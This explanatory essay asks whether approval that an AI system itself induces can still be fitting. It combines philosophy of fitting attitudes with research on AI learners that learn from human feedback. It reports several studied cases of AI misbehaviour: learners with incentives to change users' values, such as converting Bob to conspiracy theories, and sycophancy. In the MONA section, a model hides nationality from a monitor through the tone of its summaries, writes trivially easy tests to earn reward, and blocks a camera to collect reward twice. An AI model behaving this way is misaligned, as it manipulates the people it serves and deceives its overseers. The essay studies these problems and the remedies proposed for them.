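# When an AI system shapes the approval it learns from, and whether that approval can still be fitting

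## Fitting approval and how a learner comes to shape it

Many AI systems learn what people value from their reactions. A recommender system, which picks the next song or video, learns from clicks and star ratings. Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. These systems also affect the reactions they learn from. A person who has spent a year listening to songs a recommender picked may have developed a taste she would not otherwise have, which her ratings now reflect.

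"Approval" here means any favourable reaction to something, whether a person feels it, states it, or gives it as a rating, choice or click. A "learner" is a system that infers what people value from their reactions and acts on what it infers. Approval is "induced" if a person has it partly because of what the learner did. The problem is whether induced approval can still be the right reaction to its object, in the sense philosophers call "fitting", and what a learner should infer from it.

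### What makes a reaction fitting

In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, the philosopher Mason defines a fitting emotion as one that its object merits. Fear fits what is dangerous, admiration fits the admirable, and shame fits the shameful. Fear of a placid old dog is unfitting because the dog poses no threat. Mason also holds that an emotion must be proportionate to its object, so strong admiration for someone who is only slightly admirable does not fit, and neither does faint shame at something very shameful. By the same standard, a five-star rating can be too high for a song that deserves three.

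A reaction can be useful without being fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes a case, adapted from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud. You would be better off valuing the mud if you could, but it would still be worthless. A reaction can also be fitting but morally bad to feel. Mason's example is a recently widowed parent whose full grief would risk further harm to the children.

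Some philosophers also separate fit from justification. In *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?*, Deonna and Teroni use "fitting" to mean correct, rather than justified or rational. In this sense, a hiker's fear of a lifelike rubber snake is reasonable but not fitting, because the snake is harmless. Philosophers still disagree about whether fit consists in accurate representation of the object, support from reasons, or something more basic than either.

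Fittingness matters to a value learner because an old and influential account of value is built on it. Rabinowicz (2013), in *Value*, states this fitting-attitude account as the view that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude. A thing has final value if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is fitting to favour it for its effects. Most current defenders hold that fittingness explains value and does not merely correlate with it, so that a person is admirable because it is fitting to admire them.

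The fitting-attitude account falls between two rivals. Primitivists, of whom G. E. Moore is the standard example, hold that nothing more basic explains goodness. Subjectivists explain value entirely through the responses people do or would have, without appealing to merit. A subjectivist might say that an admirable person is one whom anybody would admire after learning and reflecting on all the facts. The fitting-attitude account also ties value to human responses, but it requires that the object merit them. It also allows merit to vary from person to person. For example, shame at a shameful act is fitting for whoever did it and perhaps for those close to them, but not for just anyone.

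If the account is right, approval is a sensible place to look for value. But value depends on what merits approval, while a log of ratings records what people did approve of. A learner can change what people approve of without changing what merits approval.

### How a system learns from approval

The standard method for training language models on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between its outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts approval. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. The reward model stands in for people because they could not rate as many outputs as training requires.

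Most reward models of this kind rest on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives each output a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. The scores therefore summarise those choices, but the formula has no term for how a person came to prefer A.

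Preference training is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert says also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Lambert credits preference training mainly with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so human approval still does much to shape a model's taste and tone.

Ordinary users can supply the approval in place of paid raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people left on replies from Meta's live chatbot. Hearts are rare, about one per thousand messages. The team assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to estimate the chance that a reply would receive one. They then trained new versions of the chatbot on a mixture of this score and scores for helpfulness and safety, and randomly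 assigned users to them. A small weight on hearts raised the share of replies that received one by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

The replies had become more cheerful. The version with the larger weight also said goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn, because messages containing "bye" had drawn hearts at twice the average rate in the training data. This shows how far a system can go to increase a signal of approval, but it is not evidence that anybody's taste changed. Users may have liked cheerful replies all along and received more of them. The experiment counted hearts, which can't show whether the preferences of the people giving them had shifted.

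### The loop

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, describe a cycle in which users' choices supply the data for training recommenders, the recommenders influence later choices, and those choices feed the next round of training. With the change in the person made explicit, one turn of the cycle has four steps:

1. The system produces an output: a song, a reply, a ranking.
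2. The output changes the person a little, in what she knows, expects or enjoys.
3. Her next ratings, clicks or requests differ from those she would otherwise have given.
4. Developers retrain the system on that feedback, and it produces different outputs.

Companies run this cycle in real products. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta developed 15 versions of the AI characters in its messaging apps between January 2024 and September 2025. After each release, the team sampled conversations, trained reward models, then trained and released a new chat model. Seven of the eight versions after the public launch beat the baseline on engagement in week-long randomised tests. The main reward came from trained annotators because the team found user signals noisy. The team used two of those signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within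 ten minutes, only to select training examples.

Users still influence the feedback when hired annotators provide it, because many of the conversations the annotators judged came from people who had been talking to an earlier version of the assistant. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, and that repeated choice need not reveal a fixed, independent preference.

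The second step, the change in the person, is the hardest to establish. The best-controlled evidence comes from laboratory work on recommendations. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, participants named prices for digital songs after seeing recommendations, which the researchers assigned at random in one study. The recommendations shifted what people would pay, with a similar effect when everyone had to listen to a sample of the song first. According to the Carlson School of Management's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), each extra star on a five-star scale raised the price people offered by 10 to 15 percent. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, viewers who had just watched a television programme rated it closer to the rating the system had shown them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues add in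 *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that such ratings contaminate the system's later inputs. They found that graphical displays reduced the distortion more than numerical ones, but no display removed it.

It is unclear from these results whether the rating on the screen made viewers enjoy the programme more or only moved their answers closer to that number. The prices are some evidence that enjoyment changed, since people offered more for a song they had just sampled, but a displayed number can also influence the price someone offers.

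*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows that a person's feedback can change while their underlying standard stays the same. Participants compared short drives in a simple game, where players lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and fifty for reaching the goal. A person can prefer the drive that has collected more points so far or the one that shows better decisions, and these may be different drives. The researchers pushed people towards one basis for comparison or the other by displaying the relevant quantity, training them, or rewording the question. Display and training brought answers close to the intended basis, while rewording worked only in some settings. The points in the game never changed, so a learner that interpreted the new answers as new values would have been wrong.

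The evidence is better for single steps of the loop than for the whole loop, which is harder to observe. Pedreschi and colleagues complained that existing studies seldom record what the system had recommended before each choice, or how often platforms retrain their systems.

### Three routes to the same five stars

A music assistant plays a listener a difficult modern string quartet and asks for a rating. She gives it two stars. Three months later she gives the same recording five stars because of what the assistant did in between. The assistant could have changed her rating in any of three ways.

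The system could have persuaded her by explaining the piece. It could have told her that the cello opens with a four-note figure, that the other players pass it around upside down and at half speed, and that it returns whole near the end. She would then have listened for these things and heard them.

Or it could have said nothing and put the quartet in her evening playlist twice a week. The dissonances would stop grating, and after a while she would look forward to them. This is habituation, a change in a reaction through repeated exposure, without argument.

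Or the assistant could have told her that clever people love this quartet. She would like to be clever, and she mistakes the small pleasure of belonging for pleasure in the music. This is manipulation, at least if we define it broadly as influence that works by leading a person's beliefs, desires or feelings astray. Even a true remark can manipulate in this way. If good judges do love the quartet, their opinion gives her some reason to listen to it again. But the assistant makes the remark because it appeals to her vanity, and it would have worked as well for a worthless piece.

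The example leaves open whether the quartet is a masterpiece or an empty exercise. The rating is five stars in all three histories, so a reward model trained only on ratings cannot distinguish them. Training can also reward the assistant for whichever route raises ratings most reliably.

### Three questions about one rating

Her approval of the quartet is fitting if the music merits that much enthusiasm, from her or from anyone.

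Whether her approval is evidence of value depends on how it came about, even if it is fitting. A rating supports the claim that the quartet is good only to the extent that a good quartet was more likely to receive it than a poor one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that listeners who hear an explanation give five stars to 60% of good quartets and 20% of poor ones. Five stars from such a listener should then move someone from even odds that the quartet is good to odds of three to one. Suppose also that flattered listeners give five stars 70% of the time, whatever the quality. Their five stars should leave the odds unchanged, even though some who give them are enthusiastic about music that deserves it.

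The learner could act on her approval by playing her more such music, recommending the quartet to other people, or using the same method on the next listener. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which it is far from obvious whether a learner may act on the approval it has shaped. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about her health instead. She ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, which would have horrified her earlier self. Carroll and colleagues ask which of her preferences should have authority, and her present satisfaction alone cannot settle that.

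The answers can differ. The listener's approval might fit and still be useless as evidence, as when flattery wins her approval for a piece that happens to be a masterpiece. It might fit and be good evidence even though the assistant should not have produced it, perhaps because she had asked for quiet background music and no lessons. And if she has come to love an empty exercise, playing it for her on request may be harmless.

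Five views give different accounts of what induced approval is worth:

- Only the object decides whether approval fits, so the way the listener came to love the quartet has no bearing on whether it deserves her love.
- New approval creates new value, so the quartet becomes good for her when she comes to approve of it.
- Approval counts only if it was formed in the right way, which favours the explanation, rules out the flattery and leaves the playlist in doubt.
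- A learner should disregard any approval that it could have influenced, whether or not the approval fits.
- Approval must hold up across a person's earlier, later and better-informed selves, so her five stars count if those other versions of her would stand by them.

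## Why learning from approval rewards changing it

Suppose the music assistant's training adds up every rating the listener gives over a year. The assistant can then raise the total by spending three months changing her taste, because each later rating will be higher. This works whether or not the quartet deserves five stars. Carroll and colleagues worked out when this kind of influence increases the total, using a standard model of decision-making that they modified to let a person's values change over time.

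### A decision process in which values can change

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the system can take, a rule for how likely each next state is, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total score.

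The version that Carroll and colleagues propose, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the states of the world.
- Θ, the states of mind the person could be in. Each one is written θ.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the system takes action a when the world is in s and the person in θ.
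- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that step.

An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and a person can score the same step differently in different states of mind. The symbol θ covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Informally, Carroll and colleagues take a person's reward function to be whatever the best available learning method would infer from her feedback at that moment. If the listener learns to hear the cello's four-note figure, gets used to the dissonances or enjoys being thought clever, θ changes, but the model has no symbol for whether her evaluation fits the music.

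Influence needs a baseline, since people also change by themselves. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, which always takes an action that does nothing. The person's values may still drift under this policy, and the probabilities of the various paths they could take make up her "natural reward evolution". A policy π influences her if it makes those probabilities different:

P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop).

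Here H is the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the scores. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. If even one optimal policy left her natural development alone, the system could do as well as possible without influencing her, so the objective would create no influence incentive.

Inaction is harder to define in a real product than in theory because a recommender, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues admit that the default they chose for one of their recommender examples is somewhat arbitrary.

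### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one person, Bob. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original values whenever the system does nothing. With his original values, Bob scores seeing conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

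Suppose training scores each step by the values Bob has when the step begins. The first conspiracy theory then scores −100 points, and each later one scores +100. The table compares the conspiracy theories with doing nothing, both under this rule and under one that scores every step by the values Bob ends up with. Doing nothing scores the same under both rules because Bob's values never change.

| Steps counted | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracies throughout, scored by Bob's values at each step | Show conspiracies throughout, scored by Bob's final values |
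|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

With step-by-step scoring, influencing Bob becomes worthwhile from the third step. The system's best policy is then to convert him, even though he would have hated the idea beforehand.

No policy is best by both sets of values. With his original values, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but with his new values he wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous. They use a second example with the same numbers to show that the numbers alone can't resolve the ambiguity. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at 100 and would want the trainer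 to nudge her even when she is tired.

Many people who object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. A learner that has only the scores must treat the two cases alike. Any difference lies in something the model omits, such as the merits of conspiracy theories and exercise, or the way each change came about. Anyone who holds one of the five views has to say what the difference is or deny that there is one.

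### Scoring by current or final approval

Carroll and colleagues call the step-by-step rule in Bob's case real-time reward. It adds up R_θt, the score each step t gets under the values the person holds at t. This is attractive because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning maximise something close to this, since a click reflects the user's values when she clicks.

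Final reward instead scores every step by the values the person has at the end. The case for this rule is that people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But it encourages influence even more, because the original Bob's objection is never counted. After a single step, converting him already scores 100 points, against 10 for leaving him as he is. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences similar to final reward, because raters compare answers after reading them. If an answer has flattered a rater or hidden something from her, she judges it in the state of mind it produced.

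These objectives only loosely match real training. Raters often judge other people's conversations, so the system's incentive is to influence the rater, who may be nothing like the user. The match also assumes that the system has enough information to tell one state of mind from another. In practice, a reward model blends the judgements of many people in many moods, and Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect the blend to balance them correctly.

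Real-time reward can even favour a change that the person rejects both before and after it. Suppose she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her usual state of mind, but inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the altered state. She prefers inaction in both. Yet over two steps, leaving her alone earns 10 points, while influencing her first and then leaving her alone earns 25, because the altered person gives everything higher scores. This result depends on treating a point from one state of mind as worth the same as a point from the other, which real-time reward does without justification.

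Carroll and colleagues argue that if the original Bob defended himself by objecting more strongly, in proportion to the time he would spend as a conspiracy theorist, the converted Bob could raise his own scores to match, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

Keeping the reward model up to date doesn't remove the incentive to change a person's criteria. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) observes that one person's criteria shift with experience, and proposes a model that infers her current reward function from examples of her preferences. This would help if her criteria changed without the system's influence. But a system that maximises an accurately updated score over many steps is maximising real-time reward, so it can gain by changing her criteria.

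Designers could instead score outcomes by the person's initial values, by the values she would have had without the system, or by a standard that all her possible selves accept. Later sections discuss these proposals.

### Why long horizons favour influence

Influence usually lowers the reward at first, because a system that is working to change someone's values is not satisfying the ones she already has. For Bob, the first conspiracy theory earns 110 points less than leaving him alone, and each later one gains 90, so two later ones more than make up the loss.

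Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases. The world has finitely many states, and each action has one certain result. The person has two possible reward functions. Some action that the system can reach switches her from the old one to the new one, and she can't switch back. (Bob falls just outside this class because he recovers when the system does nothing, although the arithmetic is much the same.)

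The theorem compares two long-run averages. The first is the best score per step that the system could earn without ever changing her, judged by her old values. The second is a score per step that it could earn after changing her, judged by her new values. If the second average is higher by any fixed margin ε, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. This is because the gain grows to about εh points over h steps, which eventually exceeds any fixed number of points lost in changing her.

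So it is enough that the new person is easier to please. The theorem applies whether she has learned to hear what is good in difficult music and will enjoy it for decades, or her standards have collapsed.

The theorem is also about optimal policies, which a trained system may never find. It shows what successful optimisation would lead to, but experiments are needed to find out how often real systems achieve it.

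### Tracing the path from action to reward

The calculations so far require every score, but a cruder test requires only a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward and circles for everything else, with arrows running from causes to effects.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has this incentive over a person's opinions if it could earn a different score by setting her opinions separately from everything else its action affects. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates the accompanying test. For a single decision, a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action through her opinions to the reward.

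Consider a news recommender that earns a point for every click. In a causal diagram, one path runs directly from the article to the click, because the reader clicks on what already interests her. Another runs from the article to her opinions and then to her later clicks. The second path allows an incentive to change her opinions, and it would disappear if the articles didn't affect her opinions or her opinions didn't affect the reward. Rainy days may also bring more clicks, but the articles don't affect the weather, so the recommender has no control incentive over it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised an earlier definition for counting events like rain, which a system can't bring about.

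The test is better at ruling incentives out than at establishing them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. The system can't gain by changing a reader's opinions if no path runs through them, but if there is a path, someone has to look at the actual effects to find out whether it can gain.

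Everitt and colleagues studied a wider problem that includes feedback tampering, in which a system improperly influences the feedback that trains or updates its reward function. In one of their invented cases, an agent is supposed to learn whether its task is to gather rocks or diamonds, but it finds that it can get more reward by altering its reward function and avoiding correction. They also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, which would be a present-day case if true.

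A system that learns from a person's approval can tamper with its feedback by changing her, but not every change in her is tampering. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as breaking a condition that the designers relied on to align the reward function with their intentions. Flattering the listener about the quartet probably breaks such a condition, while explaining the cello part probably doesn't. The causal diagram has the same arrows in both cases, so somebody has to decide in advance which influences are improper.

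### Incentives, intentions and side effects

Whether a system has an incentive depends on its objective and environment, so it can have one without a plan or any understanding of the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use intention in a weak sense, in which an agent affects something intentionally if it has an incentive to affect it and does. A recommender could meet this standard by trial and error, without anything resembling a thought about its users.

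A system can also change people when it gains nothing by doing so. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Its random actions might still push a person's values in some direction. The system has no control incentive over her values, because they don't affect its reward, and most researchers would call the change a side effect. Carroll and colleagues still define it as an influence incentive, since every optimal policy changes her. They chose this broader definition because side effects can't be assumed to be harmless.

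The broader definition suits a learner that has to interpret approval. If a playlist accidentally makes the listener fond of the quartet, her approval is induced just as much as if the system had gained from it, and her five-star rating is just as doubtful as evidence. The narrower definition is more useful for predicting what further training will do, because training strengthens rewarded behaviour.

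### Shortening the horizon

If long horizons reward a system for influencing people, designers could shorten them. A fully myopic objective scores only the next step, using the person's current values. This protects the original Bob, who scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, the same objective keeps showing him conspiracy theories, because he now scores them at 100 and inaction at −100.

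A shorter horizon removes some of the system's influence on approval. During training, a system that looks only ten steps ahead can't discover a strategy that takes twenty. It also has no incentive to give up reward now for a change whose benefits arrive after the horizon ends.

Clickbait takes only one step to earn a click, but the misled reader is disappointed and trusts the feed less afterwards. A myopic system optimizes for the click without accounting for the loss of trust, while a system with a longer horizon can account for both and may learn that honest headlines earn more clicks over time. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They add that a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make users addicted, which takes time and would have been out of reach with a shorter horizon.

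Sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, can also happen in one step. A chatbot can infer what a user believes from her question and tailor a single reply to that belief.

Influence can be the better choice at intermediate horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better choice for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, and inaction is better for anything shorter or longer. A designer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 steps would miss the problem.

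It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, always the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It never plans a sequence, but the watch time it predicts depends partly on its own later choices. Each time developers retrain the predictor on sessions from the latest version, the predictions take those choices into account, and the next version improves on them. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions, repeating this leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. They doubt that real predictions are that accurate, and real audiences change in the meantime, so the convergence is probably incomplete.

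### Incentives that short-sighted training only hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already shown by experiment that short-sightedness is hard to guarantee. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives, such as a change in what readers click on.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. An incentive that is not hidden is "revealed", but the learner may still fail to pursue it through bad luck or lack of ability. So a recommender that leaves its users' interests alone might have no incentive to change them, or might have one that its training method hides.

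Krueger and colleagues built a simple game to find out what reveals a hidden incentive. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the score in the next round by a full point. A learner trained only on the current round should always defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way did.

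The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to cooperate. The rewards hadn't changed and each learner still trained on the current round alone, but selection favoured those that happened to do well over several rounds. Q-learning, a common algorithm, sometimes cooperated even without selection. In three of five runs it did so 80% to 90% of the time, because it usually repeated its last move and so came to associate cooperating with good results.

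Krueger and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a simulated news service, where readers grew more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and readers who liked the recommendations came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive.

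These readers were simulated, and the researchers programmed their interests to shift. The experiment is therefore evidence about training methods, not about how easily real readers change. But selection among systems trained for short-term results is common outside the laboratory. A company that keeps whichever chatbot version does best in a month-long engagement test is selecting for effects that take a month to develop, even if it trained each version on single replies.

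As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its own influence. This "context swapping" worked well in the simple game but not in the news service. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later reran the news simulation and found that swapping slowed the change in readers' interests at first but eventually increased it, because the recommenders ended up more accurate. Their own method, which removes the incentive to control readers' interests, reduced the change without stopping it. Removing the incentive can't prevent all drift, because readers in this simulation always become more interested in what they see, even when the system chooses articles at random.

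Preventing all change would not be a good aim either. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them, because the second might also block changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

### Approving a step in advance

A more recent proposal keeps the short horizon but gives the system foresight from another source. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system chooses the action with the highest sum of present and future rewards. Under MONA it chooses the action that maximises

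r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer may look as far ahead as she likes. But she must judge the action by whether it seems a good idea, without seeing how it turned out.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over later ones. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over both current and later ones. If the music assistant were trained with MONA, it would gain nothing now from ratings the listener might give in three months. It would play the quartet tonight only if that pleased her immediately or if the overseer thought it a good step.

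The MONA paper tests its method in three settings. In one, a language model first wrote tests for some code and then wrote the code, earning points for each test the code passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests. The model trained with MONA earned fewer points in training but wrote better code, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests.

In another setting, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision using only the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more or less favourably. The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent could block a camera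 to collect its reward twice. The ordinary agent learned to do this if it planned far enough ahead, but the MONA agent did not.

The ban on using outcomes was essential. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from the summary, the trained model went back to signalling nationality. This suggests that a system that learns from people should not count a listener's later satisfaction as approval of the steps that produced it.

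None of the three settings included a person whose tastes could change, so the case for using MONA against induced approval rests on the incentive analysis. Under MONA, the system can still gain by making the overseer think well of the present action, so the method can't prevent sycophancy that takes a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this large gap. MONA also doesn't control how developers choose between finished models. If they kept whichever MONA-trained assistant had the most satisfied users after a year, the results of Krueger and colleagues suggest that the incentive to change those users could return.

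MONA also makes an agent less capable, and its designers did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. An agent that follows only plans its overseer can recognise as good will miss good plans that she can't recognise. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder but which proved brilliant. Something similar could happen with taste. If the listener who gives the quartet two stars is also the overseer, she may see no point in spending an evening learning to hear it, even if the music merits five.

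## The view that only the object decides whether approval fits

On this view, only the music determines whether approval of the string quartet is fitting. If the quartet merits five stars, a five-star rating fits whether the listener learned to follow the cello or wanted to seem clever. We may learn a good deal about her and the assistant from how she came to approve, but that history can't make her approval fitting or unfitting.

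### The comparison with true belief

The usual case for the view begins with belief. Klement points out in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) that if the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, whether it came from looking, an overactive imagination or a blow to the head. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, whom Na'aman quotes and criticises in *The Rationality of Emotional Change*, treat emotions in much the same way. They hold that an emotion presents its object as dangerous, funny or shameful, and fits if the object really is so. Na'aman calls this the object view.

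An emotion can be fitting even if it would be wrong to feel it, like the widowed parent's full grief. According to a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, D'Arms and Jacobson call it the moralistic fallacy to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it's wrong to feel it, for example that a sexist joke isn't funny because it's wrong to laugh at it. Someone who concludes that the quartet doesn't deserve the listener's love because the assistant shouldn't have flattered her makes a similar mistake.

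On this view, approval can fit by luck. In *The Fittingness of Emotions*, Naar quotes Deonna and Teroni's example of Bernard, who is elated because an unreliable informant has told him good news about his wife's health. The news happens to be true, so his elation is correct, though he has no good reason for it. Similarly, a hypnotist might make someone admire a stranger who turns out to deserve admiration.

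Something does seem to be missing in such cases. Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, describes a person whose life is going well but who feels happy because of a pill. She conforms to her reasons for happiness without responding to them. A defender of the object view can accept this and say that her happiness still fits her life, and that the fault lies in how it arose. Kahane also thinks that conforming without responding is better than not conforming. If an inhibition keeps someone from grieving, it would be better for her to grieve by artificial means than not at all.

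The way people argue about taste also supports the view. To convince the flattered listener that her enthusiasm is misplaced, a friend has to talk about the quartet, perhaps by showing that its promising opening leads nowhere. If the friend mentions only the flattery, the listener may begin to doubt her own judgement, but she hasn't learned of any fault in the music.

The object view also avoids the conclusion that almost everyone's tastes are unfitting. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, describes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that people of his generation who had studied philosophy at Oxford tended to accept a certain technical distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Musical taste probably depends at least as much on where a person grew up. If a cause unrelated to merit were enough to make approval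 unfitting, hardly anyone's approval would fit, with or without AI systems.

### What an origin can show

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief or practice merely by how it began. The Blog of the APA's *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which attacked smoking bans by pointing out that Nazi Germany had introduced them. The evidence that smoking is harmful doesn't depend on who acted on it first. Someone who inferred that love for the quartet is unfitting merely because flattery produced it would commit the same fallacy.

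But some arguments from origin are good. Klement argues that if a process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones, the fact that it produced a belief is evidence for that belief. It is harder to use a belief's origin to show that the belief is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable but still right half the time, so learning that a belief came from the toy doesn't show that it is false. The process would have to be "anti-reliable", or wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

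Flattery that works equally well whatever the piece of music is like the toy. Its success with this quartet gives the learner no reason to think the quartet is bad.

If the listener finds out about the flattery, she can't use her approval as evidence that the flattery didn't mislead her. Vavova imagines an experiment in which everyone reads the same data on pet therapy, but half the participants first see hidden cues that push them towards one reading of it. A participant becomes convinced that pet therapy works, then learns about the cues but not which group she was in. She can't reason that because pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have been in the group that didn't see the cues. Vavova holds that she must assess her reliability on grounds independent of the belief in doubt. Likewise, the enthusiasm of people a learner has persuaded can't prove that its persuasion reveals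 merit.

### Attitudes that depend on their own past

Na'aman argues that an attitude can become less fitting even while its object keeps the features that made it fitting. A joke stays funny, but it may be unfitting to be amused by it all week. A friend's death remains a loss, yet grief can fittingly lessen. Na'aman calls these attitudes rationally self-consuming, because they fit less the longer they last. How long the attitude has lasted matters, rather than the time since the event, because someone who hears of the death long afterwards still has the whole course of grief ahead of her.

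Other attitudes are self-augmenting. It isn't fitting to love someone you met last week as you might love a person you have known for years. A private detective could learn as much about that person as you know, but would lack your history with them. Na'aman suggests, more speculatively, that enjoying art is similar. Long engagement with a kind of music might make greater enjoyment of it fitting, even if the listener's skill and taste had barely improved.

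Na'aman treats duration as a background condition, which helps to explain why something else counts as a reason for an attitude but isn't itself a reason. The reason for grief is still the death. Marriage can also be a background condition. Anyone may fittingly admire a great artist, but pride in her achievements becomes fitting for the person who marries her.

D'Arms and Jacobson think that amusement at the joke still fits on the eleventh hearing but has become hard to feel, as it would be in a bad mood. This is plausible for jokes but less so for grief, because it implies that someone who has recovered after twenty years feels less than the death merits.

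If Na'aman is right, it is still an open question whether the cause of approval matters, or only how the approval develops over time. Imagine two listeners who have heard the quartet twice a week for three months, with the same slowly growing pleasure. One chose it herself, and the assistant put it in the other's playlist. Na'aman's claims about duration apply equally to both. They even slightly favour habituation over hypnosis, because the playlist gives the listener a history with the quartet, while a hypnotist would produce the same fondness overnight.

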